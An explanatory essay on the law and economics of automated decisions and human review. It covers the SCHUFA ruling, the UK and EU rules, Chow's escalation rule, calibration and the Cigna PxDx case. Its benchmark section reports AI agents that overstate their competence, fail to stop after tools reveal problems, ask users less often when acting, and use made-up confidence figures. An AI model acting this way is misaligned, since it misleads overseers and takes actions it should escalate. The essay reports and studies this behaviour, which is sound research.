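In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. Had the court agreed, the applicant might have been unable to hold either company responsible. The bank could have said that an employee made the decision, but it could not have explained the score. SCHUFA, which could explain it, could have denied deciding anything.

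The referring court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment does not give a percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score, so companies have to guess. The score surely counts as the decision if loan officers approve one low-scoring applicant in 100, and probably doesn't if they approve 40. The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys fraud scores from a vendor and refuses nearly every claim the vendor flags. If so, adding an employee at the end of the process would not take the arrangement outside Article 22.

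### The UK's change and the EU's proposal

The UK used to have the same rule but has largely reversed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows fully automated decisions with significant effects, provided the organisation tells the people affected about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A British insurer can therefore automate refusals of pet claims, because a dog's medical records are not sensitive data about a person. To automate refusals of customers' medical claims, it would need their explicit consent or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

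In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

| | Existing EU rule | Commission's proposal | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed if one of the same three conditions applies | Allowed with safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Decisions needed for a contract | Automation itself must be necessary | Allowed even if a person could have made the decision | No special exception needed |
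| Human intervention on request | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes, under the same exceptions | Yes |

The change in the second row would matter most to insurers and banks, which would no longer need to argue about whether their staff could have done the work. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal, and the existing wording applies until an amendment takes effect.

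### Suspending a worker's account

The EU's Platform Work Directive has a stricter rule for companies such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make a decision that does equivalent harm, even if the worker consents to automation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. If a government is late, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and have to rely on Article 22 in the meantime.

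California's new law on dismissals is weaker than the directive, which requires a manager to make the decision. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a person must "corroborate" its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). A manager who confirms the software's findings may satisfy that rule.

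A platform trying only to limit the harm from errors would not always adopt this rule. Suppose software wrongly suspends 20 workers in every 1,000 suspensions and staff wrongly suspend 30. If each review costs €20, the platform must spend €20,000 per 1,000 suspensions to wrongly suspend ten more workers. The rule also seems to conflict with the case for short automated holds. If a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m., the safest response may be for software to block the driver until someone can investigate in the morning. The directive has no obvious exception for a brief suspension, so the platform needs a person on duty all night.

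A defender of the directive could reply that the platform measured those error rates itself, and that a wrongly suspended driver bears most of the loss. A legal limit on automation can correct for losses that the deployer ignores. But if that is the reason for the limit, better evidence about those losses should be able to change it, whereas a right to a human decision would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

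### The claimed right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a basis for a right to have a human, rather than a machine, make a decision. He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to treat them as individuals, and harm to others. He found that none justified a general right, and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, people could demand that the machine meet legal standards of accuracy and fairness, but not that a person replace it.

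Some people object to full automation on grounds of dignity, because software treats a person as one more instance of a pattern. A claims handler who follows a script and has three minutes per file does much the same. The objection therefore supports a right to a careful human decision, which is considerably more expensive than what most organisations offer.

Evans argues that an AI may not give people a meaningful hearing because "no mind considers their arguments". Being heard could mean that the decision-maker takes account of what you said and could change the outcome because of it. A language model can arguably do this, and a tired official may not. Being heard could also mean that another person understands what happened to you, which an AI can't provide by being more accurate. Being understood by a person seems important for a parent in a custody case and much less so for someone claiming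 $300 for spoiled food.

Evans points out that an AI can't be held accountable for its decisions and that its developers disclaim responsibility. Legislators could solve much of this problem by making the deployer liable. Human involvement doesn't guarantee accountability, since many officials took part in Robodebt and compensation still took years.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. Unlike a machine, a judge who sends people to prison could one day stand trial. This is a good reason to keep human judges in criminal cases, even if they are no more accurate than machines, but it has little bearing on routine questions such as whether a parcel arrived.

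Requiring a person to make the decision can have serious drawbacks. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit. Staff take six months and get 10% of the cases wrong, while a machine takes a day and gets 6% wrong. Requiring staff to decide would produce 40 more mistakes and make everyone wait longer. Vos cautions that people may need months to accept bad news however quickly it arrives, but applicants can do that while receiving the benefit they are owed.

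Most of these arguments support a waivable right to a human decision better than they support a ban. Applicants could then choose between a quick automated decision and waiting for a human one. Such a right works less well in disputes between two parties, because one side could insist on a human judge when the other wants a quick decision. The European Convention on Human Rights also guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos thinks an AI probably does not qualify, although he acknowledges that others disagree.

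### Gates that change at the border

A simple way to identify a legal limit on automation is to check whether practice changes at a border. Suppose an insurer uses the same software for home insurance claims in Dublin and Belfast, with the same error rates and staff costs. In Belfast, it may generally let the software refuse claims as long as customers can get a person to intervene. In Dublin, it can do so only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. If the insurer has staff decide refusals only in Dublin, the cost of errors can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cities.

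The insurer should record which of its gates exist for legal reasons. Better test results would not allow it to remove the gate in Dublin. If the EU adopts the Commission's proposal, the insurer may be allowed to remove that gate, but the change in the law would not show how often the software wrongly refuses a claim.

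## Escalation: sending individual cases to a human

Deployers will rarely want an AI system to make every decision in a class, even when they may lawfully automate the whole class. For example, Allianz's German pet insurance system sends the claims it is uncertain about to a human, and a rule set in advance could not have identified those claims.

### Triggers

Deployers can use several triggers, each of which detects some problems and misses others.

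| Trigger | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Cases the system finds difficult | Confident mistakes |
| A sum over a limit | Cases where a mistake would be expensive | Small losses that do serious harm |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | An unreadable receipt, or weather records that contradict the claimant | False evidence that is complete and consistent |
| A fraud signal | Cases that resemble past frauds | New kinds of fraud |
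| Signs of vulnerability | People whom a mistake or delay would hurt most | People who don't mention their difficulties |
| A request for a human | Facts or objections that the form has no place for | People who don't know they can ask |
| Random selection | Errors that set off no other trigger | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |

A limit on the amount usually serves as a gate, but the insurer also needs it as a trigger if the amount can change during processing. For example, someone might claim $300 for spoiled food, and the system might then find that the policy also covers the $900 freezer.

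A manager who approves triggers one at a time may underestimate how many cases they will send to staff in total. If the first six triggers each fire independently on 2% of cases and the insurer also selects 1% at random, about 12% of cases go to staff.

Random selection sends people cases that show no sign of trouble, which helps reveal when an AI's accuracy has been overestimated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer a query or defer it to an expert, where only expert review shows whether an answer was right. If the first few reviews make the model look accurate at some confidence level, it stops deferring those queries, and no new evidence comes in to correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst about any confidence level it has little evidence on.

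The algorithm also assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. In practice error rates drift, so an insurer has to keep sampling decisions. It can use the same sample to judge whether to keep delegating that class of decisions to the AI.

### Chow's rule

The break-even rule compares the machine with staff across a whole class, and similar reasoning works for a single case. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something. In the rule's simplest form, the system declines when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from declining.

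Declining a claim means giving it to a person, who can also be wrong. Let *L* be the loss from an error, *p* the machine's chance of error on this particular claim, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the share of cases that people get wrong. If the machine decides, the expected cost is *pL*. If a person decides, it is *c* + *hL*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *c*/*L* + *h*

With *L* = $2,000, *c* = $40 and *h* = 3%, the threshold is 5%. The system should decide a claim itself if it has a 4% chance of being wrong, and escalate the claim if that chance is 6%.

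Escalating a $300 claim is worthwhile only if the machine's chance of error is above about 16%. For a $10,000 claim, the threshold is 3.4%. For a $40 claim, it is above 100%, so escalation is never worthwhile. The threshold never falls below 3%, however large the loss, because the reviewer also has a 3% chance of error. If the machine's chance of error is 2%, escalating adds errors as well as costs.

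Some versions of the rule, such as the one in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), assume that the human is always right. In this example, that assumption would lower the threshold to 2%, and the deployer would end up worse off by paying for reviews of claims between 2% and 5%. But *h* is hard to measure because it depends on how carefully reviewers examine each case.

The rule also helps explain the triggers. Low confidence and conflicting evidence suggest *p* is high. A large sum or a vulnerable claimant means *L* is high. If a loss hurts a vulnerable claimant five times as much as it would hurt other people, a $2,000 claim counts as $10,000 and the threshold falls to 3.4%. A deployer with a perfect estimate of *p* could replace most of its triggers with this calculation. Real estimates are much worse, so separate triggers make sense as a backup.

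### Risk-coverage curves

A deployer can use a *risk-coverage curve* to see how well a system's confidence predicts its errors. Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this trade-off in a 2010 paper on selective classification. Other researchers plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) covers this method.

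Suppose an insurer's system handles 10,000 claims of $2,000 each and gets 5% of them wrong. The insurer sorts the claims by the system's confidence, highest first.

| Claims | Machine's error rate in this group | Coverage if the system keeps this group and those above | Error rate on the claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6,000 | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Next 2,000 | 4% | 80% | 1.75% |
| Next 1,200 | 10% | 92% | 2.8% |
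| Last 800 | 30% | 100% | 5% |

The last two columns give four points on the curve. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat at 5%.

The break-even rule favors neither full delegation nor full human review for this class, because both cost $1 million. Delegating every claim costs $1 million in errors, while giving every claim to staff costs $400,000 in reviews and $600,000 in errors. If the system keeps the first 8,000 claims and escalates the other 2,000, the total falls to $480,000. In this example, escalating well matters much more than choosing between full delegation and none.

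### Cases that are hard for people too

The $480,000 figure is based on staff getting 3% of claims wrong whichever claims they receive, but claims that are hard for the machine may well be hard for people too. Suppose instead that staff get 0.4% of the first 8,000 claims wrong, 9% of the next 1,200 and 20% of the last 800. Their overall error rate is still 3%, but escalating the last 2,000 claims would then cost $896,000 in total, only about 10% less than delegating everything.

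The insurer can do better by using a separate value of *h* for each group. The threshold is then 2.4% for the claims the machine gets wrong 4% of the time, so the insurer should escalate them. For the claims the machine gets wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 11%, so the machine should keep them. The last 800 claims still go to staff, and the total falls to $808,000. Escalating the 4% group makes sense even though the machine is more accurate on it, because staff hardly ever make mistakes on those easier claims and do little better than the machine on the 10% group.

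*Learning to defer* methods model the human's strengths as well as the machine's. Saketos and colleagues trace the field to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, whose methods train the predictor and the rule for deferring together. To use these methods, an insurer needs records of which kinds of claim its staff get wrong, and many insurers probably don't have them. Most methods also learn from a fixed set of past decisions, but reviewers change over time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a way to learn who is good at what while assigning the work, without exceeding anyone's capacity.

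### Calibration

Chow's rule needs a trustworthy value of *p*. *Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated system will be wrong on about 50 of every 1,000 claims for which it reports 95% confidence.

A statistical model usually produces a probability directly. With a language model, the deployer can ask the model for a probability, or have it answer several times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues give the second method as their main example, but warn that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model could misread an exclusion the same way every time.

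DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. In the $2,000 example, a system that overstates its accuracy by five percentage points reports a 4% chance of error on a claim when the true chance is 9%. It therefore keeps the claim, at an expected cost of $180, when escalating would cost $100. A system that understates its accuracy by five points escalates a claim with a 1% chance of error, which costs $100, when keeping it would have an expected cost of $20.

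A system can also look well calibrated on average because it overestimates its accuracy on some cases and underestimates it on others. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini's behavior implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the implied estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

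Unfamiliar cases are the hardest to guard against, because a deployer can only check calibration on cases it has already seen. Suppose an insurer has tested its system on thousands of claims for spoiled groceries, and then a few farmers start claiming for livestock vaccines kept in the kitchen freezer. The receipts are legible and the power cut is real, so the system may report 98% confidence, even though no earlier claim depended on whether a home policy covers business stock. Software that looks for unusual inputs might also miss these claims, since they resemble the old ones in nearly every respect it can measure.

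Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases the system rejects at each threshold, which suggests a way to check the system's confidence. If raising the threshold from 5% to 6% lets the system keep 200 more claims, those claims should contain 10 to 12 errors. If staff review them and find 30, the system is overconfident.

### Whether language models recognise their limits

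Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models are poor judges of when they need help, although they do better than chance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail.

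The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so the estimates were the main problem. This is fairly good news for deployers, because they can correct a steady overestimate by raising the confidence they require, whereas they can't do much about a model that is equally confident about its good and bad answers.

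Models also differ in how much confidence they require before they act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked it to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the expected accuracy was 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how much confidence it required.

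In another test, the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so the models should have escalated whenever the expected accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65% of the time at first, and 87% of the time when the researchers stated the penalties and allowed more reasoning. A small Qwen model made almost no mistakes after the researchers trained it to work out the expected penalty. But when they stopped supplying the expected accuracy, it used a made-up figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. Getting a reliable value of *p* is much harder than doing the arithmetic in Chow's rule, which a model can easily learn and ordinary software can also do.

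For the missing-evidence trigger, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for information they lack. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks had three to five pieces of information removed or made unclear, and agents could ask a simulated human for what they needed. The four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask. On programming tasks, the scores fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. Its questions covered 61% of the gaps, and 54% of them were relevant. The test is harsh, since missing one gap was enough to fail a task, but a claims system that guesses one missing fact can also get the whole claim wrong. A smaller model trained with rewards for well-aimed questions asked better ones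 and solved more tasks.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of the tasks they should not. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Models did worst when the problem was conflicting evidence, getting both tasks right in an average of 28% of pairs. In tasks where the problem appeared only after work had begun, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had already shown the agent what was wrong. Similarly, the models in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) kept attempting reasoning problems beyond their ability, even when the instructions encouraged them to admit ignorance.

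An agent may also be less careful when carrying out a task than when its judgement is tested. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as whether to move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Every model asked the user less often when it carried out the task than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when three of the models were given a written rule for when to ask, they followed it 97–100% of the time.

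A deployer has little reason to let an agent decide which cases to escalate, even though newer models may do better. Ordinary software can compare the date on a receipt with the date of a power cut and escalate every mismatch, including any the agent would not have escalated.

### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb propose a more general written rule in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026). Their *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that an organisation authorises an agent to take alone. An action belongs in the envelope if the agent is doing what the user meant, relying on permitted evidence, following a permitted procedure and acting within its authority. An agent can rarely be certain that all four conditions hold, so it needs enough confidence that they do, and the required confidence stays the same or rises as actions become more severe.

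Their example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone on domestic trips in the same cabin if the new fare is at most $200 higher. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare rises by more than $200 or there could be a visa problem. If the agent is 98% confident that the trip is domestic, and equally confident that the cabin, fare and visa conditions are met, it can be only about 92% confident that all four are met, assuming they are independent.

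Under Chow's rule, the required confidence already rises with the stakes, from about 84% for a $300 claim to 95% for $2,000 and 96.6% for $10,000. But it stops at 97%, the reviewer's accuracy, whereas Armesto and Kolb let the organisation choose any level. An insurer that requires 99.9% confidence before paying $1 million will send claims to people who are right less often than the machine, unless it also gives those claims a much more careful review, which it can easily afford at that size. The envelope's main advantage is that it covers permission as well as accuracy. Chow's rule has no term for permission, although an agent that buys the right ticket without authority has still done something wrong.

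Nobody seems to have tested the proposal. Armesto and Kolb describe it as a framework and research agenda, and report no empirical evaluation. They suggest useful measures for a future test. *Escalation precision* is the share of escalations in which review changed the outcome or confirmed that the case needed approval. *Escalation recall* is the share of cases needing escalation that the system escalated before acting.

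Pochampally's benchmark comes closest to testing this, because some of its scenario pairs change only the stakes. Higher stakes reduced how often models acted without asking by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. But 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. The result suggests that some models barely adjust to severity on their own, which is a reason to write the rule down. It doesn't show that an agent could estimate its confidence well enough to apply an envelope.

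### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a system handles 10,000 claims a day and escalates 12% of them, or 1,200. Twenty reviewers who each decide 50 claims a day can decide 1,000, so the queue grows by 200 a day. After 30 working days, 6,000 claims are waiting and a new one takes six working days to reach a reviewer.

Suppose each claim is worth $500 and each reviewer costs $500 a day, or $10 per review. With *h* at 3%, Chow's threshold is again 5%. Suppose also that a fifth of the claims in the queue are invalid. The insurer could handle the extra 200 claims a day in four ways.

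| Response | Wrong decisions a day | Total daily cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold, so that the machine decides the 200 least doubtful claims | 12, if its error rate on them is 6% | $6,000 | Claimants for wrong refusals, the insurer for wrong payments |
| Hire four reviewers | 6 | $5,000 | The insurer for $2,000 in wages; the errors fall on either side |
| Pay by default after a deadline | 40 | $20,000 | The insurer, and later its other policyholders |
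| Refuse by default after a deadline | 160 | $80,000 | Claimants |

Hiring reviewers is the cheapest option overall, but it may not be the cheapest for the insurer. If the machine's errors are mostly wrongful refusals, raising the threshold costs the insurer almost nothing, while new reviewers cost it $2,000 a day.

Raising the threshold takes effect the same day and leaves the most doubtful claims with people. But it only reduces escalations for low confidence, and the insurer can't use it to turn away customers who have a legal right to human intervention. Both defaults are crude because they apply to whichever claims have waited longest, however doubtful they are. Paying by default works like Nebraska's deadline for treatment requests, with the same incentive to clear the queue and the same opening for fraud.

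Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, already has a default of this kind. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through. Victims bear most of the losses, because the central bank's recovery process returned only 9% of the disputed value in the cases it accepted in 2025.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system with six analysts, and about 2% of alerts expired without a review. That share rose to 77% with three analysts, and to 52% with six whose hours were spread evenly over the day instead of matching the flow of alerts. A deployer with a growing queue should therefore check its shifts before hiring anyone. The simulation used assumed review times and analyst accuracy, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real bank.

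A deployer could also vary the threshold with the backlog. Saketos and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on the backlog because each escalated case delays others. In Chow's rule, the cost of waiting belongs in *c*. If waiting costs a claimant $15 a day, a two-day backlog adds $30 to *c*, and the threshold for a $500 claim rises from 5% to 11%.

In the Pix simulation with six analysts, a rule that sent fewer alerts when the queue was long lost 22% of victims' money, while a fixed rule lost 12%. With three analysts, the two rules performed about equally. The fixed rule also blocked the most suspicious transfers without review, which helps explain its advantage with six analysts.

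If the threshold moves with the queue, the same claim might go to a person on a quiet day and to the system after a storm. This is hard to justify to someone whose claim the system wrongly refused. The insurer could avoid such refusals by moving the threshold only for payments. On busy days, the system would pay more of the doubtful claims at the insurer's expense, and a person would still decide every refusal.

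## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

Every gate that keeps a person involved is based on the assumption that the person improves the outcome. In the earlier examples, the staff's error rate was set at 3%, but people may perform quite differently when they check a machine's suggestion than when they decide from scratch. To improve on the machine, a reviewer must know or notice something it missed, have time to think about it, reach an independent view and be free to overrule the machine without penalty. The reviewer must also be right more often than wrong when overruling it.

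### What catching 30 errors in 100 is worth

Suppose an insurer puts 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into its reviewers' files, and the reviewers catch 30. If the machine gets 5% of ordinary claims wrong and reviewers catch those errors at the same rate, they would correct 15 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 claims, lowering the error rate from 5% to 3.5%.

Reviewers also overrule recommendations that were right. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *k* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *q* the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. The error rate after review is

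*m*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *m*)*q*

If reviewers spoil 1% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 4.45%. If they spoil more than about 1.6%, they add more errors than they remove.

This final error rate is the *h* in the break-even rule. If a review costs $40 and reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one, the machine should decide alone when the stake is below about $2,700. That threshold rises to about $7,300 if reviewers change 1% of the machine's correct decisions to wrong ones.

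Better software makes it harder for reviewers to help. If the machine's error rate drops to 1% and reviewers still correct 30% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs, review raises the error rate to about 1.7%. If an insurer upgrades its system without changing its review process, reviewers who used to reduce errors could start adding to them, even if they work as well as before.

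### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a valid claim, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

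Some experiments measure errors of commission by recording people's answers before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved across an important 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method with people from the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

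These rates probably understate the problem in a claims office. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, but that total includes assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Both experiments also had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which tends to reduce over-reliance. A claims handler who opens a file with "refuse" already at the top sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

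Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other studies used paid online participants, who had little stake in the answers and a reason to finish quickly. This is encouraging for an insurer with experienced adjusters, but ranking them by how many files they close would give them a similar reason to hurry.

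The safety report also describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Insurers often want a written reason when a reviewer overrules the system. If agreeing takes one click, this will discourage some corrections. Asking for a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees would be fairer, though slower.

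### People and machines together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues is the usual baseline for this question. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and July 2023, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

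People and AI working together tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. The combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was 73% accurate and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

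Reviewers help most where the machine is less accurate than they are, and deployers are unlikely to consider full delegation there. This weakens the argument for keeping a human reviewer for the sake of accuracy. But the experiments behind this finding predate current language models, which can show a reviewer the passage that supports an answer, so the finding may not apply to them.

When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the paperwork is in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students to check seven legal requirements in real debt cases from Los Angeles. They randomly gave some students an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence from the file. Those students were 5.3 percentage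 points more accurate and 26% faster than the others.

That result is a good reason to give reviewers an assistant. A court deciding whether to keep the reviewers would also have to compare them with the assistant working alone.

| Who decides | Average accuracy over the seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students alone | About 88% |
| Assistant alone | About 93% |
| Students with the assistant | About 94% |

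The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but added only about one point to its accuracy, and the study did not show that this gain was statistically significant. Catching even half of the mistakes would have raised accuracy by almost four points, so the students must also have overruled roughly 3% of the assistant's correct recommendations.

Even a small gain is more than we would expect from the meta-analysis, since the assistant was more accurate than the students on every requirement. The quotations probably helped, as *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out. However, the assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and newer models may make fewer errors for a reviewer to correct.

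### Information, time and pressure

A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs can notice that it misread them, but cannot supply a missing fact. HMRC's temporary staff had travel records but no payroll check, so they would have struggled to discover that a family had never left the country. An insurer's reviewers could catch more errors if they were allowed to phone a vet about an unclear invoice than if they were asked to read it again.

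Reviewers often lack time more than information. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each debt case. The files average about 55 pages, so an attorney who read everything would have about four seconds a page. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. In the experiment, students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had up to ten minutes a case and a checklist, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference.

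Giving reviewers more time may not stop them from deferring to the machine either. In the pathology experiment, the rate of automation bias was about 7% with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure.

The American Arbitration Association's arbitrators can rewrite a draft award, but Klemchuk's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly they must check it. Arbitrators on a fixed fee are not paid for the extra time a thorough check takes.

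Reviewers may also have reasons to agree with a machine they think is wrong. The company naviHealth allegedly threatened to discipline staff whose decisions differed too much from its algorithm's projections. Fear of blame can also discourage reviewers from overruling a system, because they are clearly responsible if they overrule it wrongly but can blame the system if they wrongly agree with it.

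### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known example of allegedly nominal human review is PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), software that the US health insurer Cigna has used for more than a decade. It compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and Cigna sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

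One of the denials was for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. But he had needed the test to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it confirmed that he did. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. A person who spent a minute thinking about the file might have noticed the problem, which a system that only matches codes could not detect.

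Quick signatures also made small claims worth refusing. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to PxDx, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a full review had cost $200, the average refusal would have lost money. Full review therefore protects patients partly by making small refusals expensive, even when the reviewer never disagrees with the software. A law that only requires a clinician to make the denial offers little protection against PxDx, because a doctor signed each PxDx denial.

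Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to the company, it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and medical directors review the mismatches. It adds that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

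The dispute over how quickly doctors approved denials matters more here than whether PxDx counts as AI, which has no bearing on whether their review was real. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna told a California court that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate but did not give another. It said that doctors could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. That review would take longer than a second but could still miss a case like van Terheyden's.

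Debby Day, a doctor and former reviewer at Cigna, said her bosses threatened to fire her if she did not work faster, as Shepherd recounts in a ProPublica newsletter. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough and objective reviews.

The California lawsuit has not yet established what happened. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits and half of the original plaintiffs. He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue, citing Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) confirms that two named plaintiffs remain.

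By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked for a schedule under which the plaintiffs would request class status by 29 October 2026 and file their final written arguments for it by mid-March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. The policies still make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead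 of the people who chose the system.

Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's signature, which suggested that a doctor had considered his case. A letter stating that software had found no match between two codes would have been more informative, and might have encouraged more people to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

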